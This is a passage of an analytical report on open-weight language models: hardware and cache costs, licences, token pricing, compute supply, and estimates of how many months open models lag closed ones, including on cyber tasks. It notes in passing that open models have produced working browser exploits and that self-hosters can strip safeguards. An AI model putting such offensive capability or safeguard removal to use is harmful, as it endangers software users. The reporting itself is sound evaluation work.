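The next table compares K3 with four other open-weight models. The weight sizes for the DeepSeek models are minimums that assume four bits per parameter, but V4-Pro and V4-Flash store most parameters outside the experts in eight bits. The last column is based only on memory, so a server of that size might still be too slow for commercial use.

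| Model | Weights | Cache for a million tokens | Machine that can hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 14 GB | Eight B300s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | at least 800 GB | 4.9 GB | Eight H200s |
| GLM-5.1 | about 754 GB | over 100 GB | Eight H200s |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | at least 374 GB | 0.89 GB | Eight H100s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | at least 142 GB | 3.5 GB | Two B200s |

More efficient attention has almost removed the cache as an obstacle to running DeepSeek's models for one user. The weights now take up more memory than the cache, and compressing the cache doesn't shrink them. Two B200s have about 370 GB of memory, enough for V4-Flash's weights and probably a couple of dozen simultaneous requests that each fill the context window.

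Hyperstack describes running K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, the 64 processors Moonshot recommends would cost $1.1 million a year, and newer GPUs cost more. Renting two B200s would cost about $70,000 a year, even at twice the H100 price. A university department or small company could afford that, but would need a much larger budget or many paying users to run K3.

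Kimi K3 can run on several kinds of chips. Nvidia's guide has configurations for 16 GB300s, 48 GB200s or 32 H200s. The guide to running the model on Huawei hardware uses four Atlas 800 A3 servers, so a provider that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips can still offer it.

### What large providers gain from scale

Scale also affects how much text each GPU produces. The Hugging Face user's 16 H200s generated about 147 tokens per second across 54 simultaneous requests, or about nine tokens per second per GPU. vLLM reports over 2,000 per GPU on large GB300 systems set up for maximum throughput. The figures are not directly comparable, because the GB300 is newer and can calculate directly with K3's 4-bit weights, the H200 cluster had not reached its limit, and the requests probably differed. But a gap of more than 200-fold makes it hard for a small provider with older machines to match a large provider's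 prices.

Open software closes part of the gap. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, trained a draft model for K3 and released it for anyone to use. On 16 GB300s, the draft model raised single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second.

To reuse stored text with K3, the server must save copies of the linear layers' state. vLLM always saves one at the end of each prompt, where the next turn of a conversation usually resumes. It can also save copies at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens, or when the same opening text appears a second time. Reuse is off by default for K3 because the design is still changing. Without it, a provider must reprocess an agent's whole history at every step.

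### What the licences allow

DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence (SemiAnalysis, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*). This licence is one of the least restrictive in common use and lets any company sell access to the model without DeepSeek's permission.

K3's licence is stricter. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compares it with the licence for K2, Moonshot's model from July 2025. That licence required companies to display the name "Kimi K2" in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. For K3, large businesses that offer models as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot. According to the newsletter Interconnected, this requirement applies to companies that resell K3 as a cloud service and have more than $20 million in annual revenue, a group that already includes almost all cloud platforms that resell models.

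An organisation that runs K3 for its own staff does not seem to need an agreement, and neither does a provider below the threshold. But a provider that small can afford only a limited number of GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, $20 million pays for about 1,140 GPUs for a year, even if the provider spends all its revenue on them. The companies best able to run K3 cheaply therefore need Moonshot's consent, which gives Moonshot some control over who competes with its service. By contrast, any large provider can undercut DeepSeek's prices with V4-Pro.

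### Running a model on one graphics card

The best graphics cards for games have 32 GB of memory, so K3's weights alone would fill 49 of them and V4-Flash's at least five. Owners of such cards have to use smaller models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's frontier, because training and inference are becoming more efficient.

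Long inputs make it harder to run a capable model on a single consumer card. At four bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes 15 GB, which leaves 17 GB free on a 32 GB card. If the model's cache takes 128 KiB per token, as Llama-3.1-8B's does, the card has room for about 130,000 tokens. Any estimate of how soon frontier performance reaches a consumer card therefore applies only to inputs that fit in memory alongside the weights. A small model could match an older frontier model on short tests even if the card can't hold a context as long as the older model's.

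The newer cache designs could remove this limit. At V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, the cache for a million tokens would take up less than 1 GB of a gaming card's memory. DeepSeek has used this design only in a model far too large for such a card, but a developer could build a small model with it. Reading a million tokens on the card would still take longer than the nearly five minutes that a model like Llama-3.1-8B takes on an H100.

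### What buyers pay

Buyers who use a provider avoid these hardware limits. For K3, Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Cached input costs $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. Moonshot lists no surcharge for long inputs.

This uniform price favours buyers with long inputs. K3 needs about 25 times as much arithmetic to generate a token with a million tokens of context as with a very short context, because its full-attention layers still attend to the whole context. Buyers with short inputs may be covering part of the cost of long ones.

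In Epoch AI's comparison, the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 costs five times as much as the open model Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor. For $300, the amount that some Apple engineers may reportedly spend on tokens each day, a user gets about 5 million output tokens from Opus 4.7 or 25 million from K2.6. The calculation assumes 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, with 80% of the input tokens charged at the cached price.

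The table applies the same assumptions to an agent session with 500,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, spread over 20 requests.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Price of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | $4 | $0.24 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | – | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | $30 | over $0.60 |

The figure for GPT-5.5 includes only the output. Part of the price difference is profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models, while Moonshot sells K2.6 close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5's output is priced 7.5 times as high as K2.6's but costs only about four times as much to produce.

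Open weights do not guarantee a low price. K3's output costs 3.75 times as much as K2.6's, close to the 3.25-fold increase in active parameters, from 32 billion to 104 billion. When K3 came out, buyers who wanted Moonshot's best model had to pay more per token, even though K3's attention is more efficient.

Running K3 on rented machines is rarely cheaper than paying Moonshot. To match Moonshot's price, Hyperstack's 32 H100s at $64 an hour would have to complete 89 of these sessions every hour, day and night. They would need to generate about 500 tokens per second while also reading the input. The 16 H200s, at the same rent per GPU, would need to generate about 250 tokens per second, but they generated 147 in the user's test. An organisation might still rent machines for privacy or to modify the model.

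### Why the price per token can mislead

The cost of a task also depends on how often the model rereads its input. Suppose an agent adds 5,000 tokens of files and results at each of 100 steps, and sends K3 its whole history each time. The last request contains 500,000 tokens, but the agent has sent over 25 million altogether. At the normal price, all that input would cost about $76. If everything except the new text is cached, it costs $8.90, and most of that still pays for rereading.

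The total cost of rereading grows with the square of the session's length. If the agent continues for another 100 steps and fills the million-token window, the input costs nearly $33, even with perfect caching. This example assumes that 98% of the input comes from the cache, while Moonshot reports only that its rate for coding work is above 90%. Condensing the history costs less and did not lower K3's score on BrowseComp, so for such tasks a full window may add cost without improving results.

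Models also differ in how much output they produce. K3 always reasons before it answers, and the vLLM team warns that it "thinks a lot", so low test scores come more often from truncated answers than from wrong ones. Reasoning counts as output, the most expensive kind of token. In the session above, K3 would lose its price advantage over Opus 4.7 if it used 52,000 output tokens where Opus used 20,000.

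Bills can rise even as the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimated that this price falls ninefold a year. A buyer who keeps giving a model the same task benefits from this decline through the access effect. But a buyer who always wants the best available model, has it reason for longer and fills a larger context window spends the savings on better performance, and may pay more each year.

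### Supply and demand

Even a provider with an efficient model needs enough chips. Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 GPUs could generate if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. About 3.4 million of these GPUs existed by the end of 2025, making up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data, then adjusted the results to fit 111 tests on real machines. The estimate assumes that each user receives at least 35 tokens per second.

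| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | World output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million tokens |

Making the input 16 times as long reduces the output by a factor of 40, mostly because the GPUs have more to read. With 128,000 input tokens per request, they process about 65 billion input and output tokens per second in total, compared with 180 billion at 8,000. So each token takes only about 2.8 times as much GPU time at the longer length. More efficient attention could reduce that factor of 2.8, but the GPUs would still have to read 16 times as much text.

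Epoch AI's estimate is pessimistic about agents in one way, because it treats every request as new, while an agent mostly sends text that the provider has already processed. With cache hit rates of 90% or more, the GPUs would have far less text to process, and supply for long inputs would be considerably higher.

Demand is harder to measure. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion input and output tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The existing GPUs could supply this for short inputs, but they could not supply most of that range for inputs of 128,000 tokens.

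Epoch AI estimates that supply grows 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length, while demand grows about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. If supply starts at 20 billion tokens per second and demand at 4 billion, demand catches up after about a year and a half. If demand starts at 200 million instead, it takes over four years. If supply starts at 6 billion, the figure for medium-length inputs, and demand at 4 billion, it takes less than five months.

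Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. Much of the growth in demand may come from small models, and more efficient models could serve the same users with fewer chips. But there are already some signs of a shortage. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times.

If demand outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Publishing weights would not prevent this, since an open model needs the same chips as a closed one of similar design. Organisations that own computers or have long-term contracts to rent them would be in the best position, while a new provider would have to rent at the higher price.

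Cost has already kept the ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from public release. Google has not published the size of that model's cache, but a single ten-million-token request would take about 1 TB with GLM-5.1's cache design, more than seven H200s can hold, and 9 GB with V4.1-Flash's. At K3's prices, reading ten million tokens would cost $30 the first time and $3 for each later question, if K3 accepted an input that long. A company might pay that to search its records occasionally, but an agent that rereads everything at each of 100 steps would cost more than $300.

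## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

The best open-weight model matches the capability that a closed model reached months earlier. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two to ten months. They differ partly because researchers test different skills and convert scores into time in different ways.

### From scores to months

The scores Epoch AI publishes for its general index, the ECI, can be used to calculate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to score higher than K2.6 when it reached 153.5 on 18 November. Counting from 17 November, the day before, K2.6 was 154 days, or about five months, behind when it came out.

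The table repeats this calculation for four dates in spring 2026. The gap in points is the best closed score minus the best open score on each date.

| Date | Event | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Z.ai releases GLM-5.1 (149.9) | 7.8 | 8.0 months |
| 20 April | Moonshot releases Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 6.1 | 5.1 months |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 | 5.2 months |
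| 28 May | No change at the top | 7.8 | 6.3 months |

The same gap of 7.8 points corresponds to lags of 5.2, 6.3 and 8.0 months. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, the gap in points jumped, but the lag barely changed, because a new closed model doesn't change the date on which closed models passed K2.6's level. Over the next five weeks, the scores didn't change, but the lag grew by a day every day.

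The lag also depends heavily on tiny differences in score. GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, so its lag is measured from August. Another tenth of a point would have moved the starting point to November and cut the lag from 8.0 months to 4.6. No benchmark can measure such a small difference reliably, which is a good reason for Epoch AI's more lenient rule of counting two models as level unless one is significantly better. If K2.6 counted as level with GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) under that rule, but not with GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9, February 2026), its lag at release would be two and a half months.

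Over longer periods, the number of months that a gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier moves. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. An eight-point gap represents about seven months of progress at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. If the leaders speed up, followers can fall further behind in points while their lag in months stays the same.

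### Epoch AI's averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The average gap was 7 points (90% confidence interval 0 to 14). The lag varied greatly over the period. It took about 14 months for an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, to catch up with GPT-4, but Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

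For January to May 2026, the average gap was four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. The half-month increase from the October estimate is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the October interval already includes four months and Epoch AI changed its method. The earlier figure averages over levels of the index and the later one over calendar days.

The 2026 average ends on 28 May, before Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the closed models of September. For the end of the year, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different measurement, comparing open models with earlier closed ones by score. It found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

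The gap looks much larger in points than in months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. An 18-point gap is compatible with a three-month lag if closed models improved very quickly in the autumn, or if Raschka's scores rank the models differently. Part of the lead also depends on Fable 5.2's maximum reasoning setting. At the next setting down, it ties with its closed rivals at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

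Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow to up to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to chips and to the outputs of closed models. Raschka's figure does not yet support this forecast.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Some researchers see a clear downward trend in the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index to measure the lag for each open model that beat every earlier open model. The lag is the time since the first closed model reached the same score. It peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind. This method measures the lag only on release days, so it leaves out the growth between releases, which added more than a month in K2.6's case.

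Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the downward line on the same index and found that it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take this date seriously and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks. The average lag across them was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the improvement in the index had come from coding. Raschka's count was 93 on 3 December 2026.

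In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single trend line is a poor measure of the gap, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose new benchmarks for each. They set the best result on each benchmark to 100 and average the scaled scores. They define the lag as the time open models take to match the era's first important closed model.

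In the early era, Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, far behind GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, and open models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind, and its May 2025 version caught up after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, in which models mostly write code and use computers, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

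Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. But they have only three eras to compare, and the last halving depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the starting point. If the starting point is instead GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their own tests, the time is only 30% shorter than in the reasoning era. The method also measures catch-up to the first model of an era. By the time K2.6 had caught up with Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released two further versions.

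Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but SemiAnalysis's own staff prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to developers who train on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

### Do public tests flatter open models?

*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post by the team that runs the coding test WeirdML, compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, which developers can hardly prepare for. The team set thresholds on each benchmark, mostly at every 5% of accuracy, and measured the lag between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open model to do so. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

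About 110 such crossings give a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. On both, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since, which contradicts the trend on the Artificial Analysis index.

The data have several weaknesses:

- Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so the team had to judge whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the team overruled some of them.
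- Some of the public scores come from the developers themselves, including all the first crossings by open models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.
- Some of the private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, which could raise its scores and make the lag look longer.
- A model that crosses a threshold first has often had a lucky run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky.

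The team also raises an objection to its own result. People who run private tests often use outside hosts for open models, instead of the developer's own service, because these hosts promise not to store the secret questions. A faulty installation on such a host can make an open model perform slightly worse without anyone noticing. Closed models don't have this problem, so it would increase the measured lag, mainly on private tests.

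CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provides the best check on this objection because it runs the models itself. It installed DeepSeek-V4-Pro on rented GPUs and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors. It had also committed to its benchmarks in advance. It found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, and so about eight months behind the frontier. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain a lag that long. DeepSeek estimates a lag of three to six months in its own report on V4, and CAISI notes that the scores in that report would put the model level with closed models only two months old.

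CAISI's results, in percent, show where the difference arises.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
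| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |

V4-Pro is close to the leaders on three public tests and far behind on the two private ones, as the objection predicts. But it is also far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. DeepSeek's report does not include that test, so the company may have had no reason to prepare for it. That test is also harder, while every model in the table scores above 90% on the mathematics test, which leaves little room for a gap. The difference between public and private tests in the LessWrong analysis probably has the same two causes, since its public set includes old tests such as MMLU, on which models already score near the maximum.

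CAISI combines its tests into one score with a method much like the ECI's. V4-Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

Two months later the lag was shorter, at six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, released in June, is similar to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8, although Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that open models trail by about seven months on a furniture-assembly test, which uses 60 photographs to test visual and spatial reasoning. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a lag of seven months can mean a large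 difference in ability.

### Lag on cyber tasks

Government institutes have studied cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, more closely than any other capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models on 70 short tasks and on several simulated networks that they must attack in many steps. It reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later Epoch AI figure of six to seven months, from October 2026.

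| Test | Open model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | – | 6 to 7 months |

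Open models do worse on long attacks against simulated networks than on short tasks, though AISI has fewer networks than tasks and considers them weaker evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on the attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it came out.

A separate Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder, measures cyber ability by how long a task takes a human expert. Open models trailed the best models by 5.7 months. Since 2024, the length of task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

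All these lags compare open models with closed models they have already matched. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. Neither GLM-5.2 nor V4-Pro had matched them, and AISI warns that the four-to-seven-month lag it found does not predict how long open models will take to do so.

Kimi K3 closed part of the gap in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But when asked to turn known flaws in Chrome into working exploits, it never gained full control, while the leading models did so for about 20 of 41 flaws.

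A model can be months behind the frontier and still be capable enough to pose a security risk. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

### What release dates hide

Every estimate so far compares release dates, but developers may have a model long before they release it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also calculate that Anthropic waited 114 days between finishing training Mythos and releasing Fable 5, if training ended in mid-February 2026.

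Open developers also delay their releases, so only the difference between the two delays affects the measured lag. If a closed developer holds a model back for four months and an open developer holds one back for one month, a six-month lag between the releases means a nine-month lag between the trained models. Outsiders rarely know either delay. Epoch AI's index also leaves out any model without enough public test results, so an internal model can't raise the measured frontier, however good it is.

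For cyber work, the lag between what the public can do with open and closed models may be shorter than the lag CAISI measured, even though the lag behind the closed laboratories' own staff is longer. CAISI tested the closed models with their external safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. On the Chrome test, Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available goals, GPT-5.5 captured 41% and GLM-5.2 captured 21%. A customer whose requests the safeguards block gets less from a closed model than its score suggests, while someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

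Closed developers also release cheaper models over time, so by the time an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, buyers may already be able to get that level cheaply from a closed developer. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 per solved task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, the older flagship it matches. But five weeks before V4-Pro came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 mini, a small model with nearly the same overall score in CAISI's tests. V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

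Comparisons of open and closed models also miss developers that catch up without publishing weights. Meta, whose Llama models were once the leading open models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. It scores 155.1 on the ECI, a level closed models first passed two months earlier. Meta was therefore much closer to the frontier than any open model, but its progress doesn't shorten the open-weight lag.

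### The developers near the frontier

The next table lists a leading model from each of eight developers, with Epoch AI's scores as of May 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no score yet.

| Developer | Model | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | 155.1 |
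| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | Open | 151.6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | Open | 149.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Closed | 149.1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 146.5 |

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, no other developer had a model that matched its score of 150. By the end of May 2026, at least five others did: Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored 150.2. Z.ai had effectively matched it too. This level of capability had spread from one developer to about seven in less than ten months. Only Moonshot and Z.ai had clearly published the weights of their models that reached this level.

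A handful of companies make the best open models. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 set a new record for open models, and the recent record-setters come mainly from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. The LessWrong team got almost the same lags, as far back as July 2024, when it counted only Chinese models. US laboratories also publish weights, but for weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out in the same week as GPT-5 and scores nine points lower.

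The lead within this group changes often. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced it in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in June, before Kimi K3 overtook it on cyber tasks a month later. Not all of these companies have the income of a large laboratory. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, enough to rent about 6,000 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour. Amazon, which has far more computers than any of them, has since started releasing open-weight models, but in December its Ergo model was almost twice as far behind the frontier as Moonshot's best model.

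## How much of the catching up comes from long-context efficiency?

Moonshot and Z.ai roughly matched GPT-5 within nine months, although they have far less compute than OpenAI. Efficient attention probably explains only a small part of this. Better data, other training improvements, distillation and growing budgets all contributed, and nobody has published an experiment that separates their effects.

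### The gap in training compute

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models and gives a confidence level for each estimate. The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in the ECI scores.

| Model | Weights | Release | ECI (interval) | Training FLOP | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 142.0 (139.5–148.5) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | Open | May 2025 | 142.2 (139.2–148.2) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
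| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | July 2025 | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | November 2025 | 145.6 (142.4–152.1) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

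DeepSeek-R1 matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, and V3.2 comes within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth. These results are hard to credit to DeepSeek's architecture, because R1 has only DeepSeek-V3's latent attention, which still attends to every token. Kimi K2 Thinking also attends to every token, and it scores only 0.9 points below V3.2 with the same estimated compute. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in size and data, but it doesn't suggest that selecting which tokens to attend to raised V3.2's general score by much.

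Grok 4 is also a poor baseline. Its compute figure is speculative, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that the model was probably inefficient for its size. If we use GPT-5 instead, the ratio falls from over a hundred to about eleven, with Kimi K2.5 scoring 1.8 points lower. V3.2 also came out five months after Grok 4. Most researchers estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to six each year, which would mean a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over five months.

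The scores are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that, within model families, ten times the compute adds about nine ECI points. V3.2's interval is nine points wide, so the uncertainty in its score alone corresponds to a tenfold range of compute.

An older pair of models shows more clearly where the savings came from. Josephson reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1-405B, about 11 times as many. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and Llama has 405 billion, also about 11 times as many. Mixture of experts can therefore account for nearly all of the difference in computation, and the attention design for very little of it.

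Final training runs are also only part of a model's cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning and $5.576 million for its base model, but the second figure excludes earlier research and test runs. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI. Total compute spending may be a better measure of the overall disadvantage, and Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two companies combined.

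### Better data and bigger models

DeepSeek's recent models changed in many ways at once. *DeepSeek-V4* introduced compressed attention together with a new optimizer and a new form of residual connection, the path that carries information from one layer to the next. Its scores therefore can't show how much each change contributed.

V4.1-Flash is a better case for the importance of data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes its base model as fully on par with V4-Pro's, with a third of the parameters. But in the published scores, V4-Pro leads on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks, by as much as 12.9 points on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests factual knowledge. V4.1-Flash leads on two programming tests, one mathematics test and MMLU-Pro. It also predicts the text of DeepSeek's internal documents and code better than V4-Pro does, and outsiders can't have tuned either model to those.

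Even with these reservations, the result is impressive for the compute. Training a model with 16 billion active parameters on 45 trillion tokens takes about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding attention, which is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for V4-Pro. More efficient attention is unlikely to be the reason, because V4-Pro already had compressed attention and DeepSeek describes the further compression as slightly harmful to quality. The model also gained a large lookup table and trained on 40% more text than V4-Flash.

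DeepSeek gives much of the credit to better data. It removed machine-written text that added little information, including the output of weaker models, and added newer code. Specialists helped define what counts as good text, and DeepSeek tested data mixtures on progressively larger models before the main training run.

DeepSeek attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" in the later stages of training to better tasks and environments. To make a programming task, one AI agent chooses a starting point in a public software project and designs the tests. Another sets up the environment and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also builds tasks from failures its employees found in the model. Another developer can copy this procedure, but needs a capable model to run it and many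 users to supply the failures.

Some of the progress also comes from giving existing models more training or more time to reason. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that open models are getting closer because of additional reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and computation at the time of use.

Kimi K3 combines better methods with a larger budget. Moonshot's Kimi team claims that K3 converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. It credits five changes: KDA; a design that lets layers read the outputs of much earlier layers; a sparser mixture of experts; better training recipes; and better data recipes. Only KDA mainly targets long inputs, and the announcement does not give each change's share of the gain. If all five contributed equally, each would multiply efficiency by about 1.2.

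K3 also has 3.25 times as many active parameters as K2, so training it on the 15.5 trillion tokens that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for K2 would take 3.25 times as much compute. Combined with the claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, this gives K3 about eight times K2's effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, size accounts for 56% of the increase. If the efficiency gain is split equally five ways, each share accounts for only 9%.

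Moonshot is one of the main inventors of efficient attention, but it seems to regard efficiency as insufficient without larger models. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that open developers have improved post-training while staying near a trillion parameters, and that they will keep falling further behind the best closed models unless they also scale up pre-training.

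### Distillation and talent

Epoch AI examines three ways followers might gain more from efficiency than leaders do: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs.

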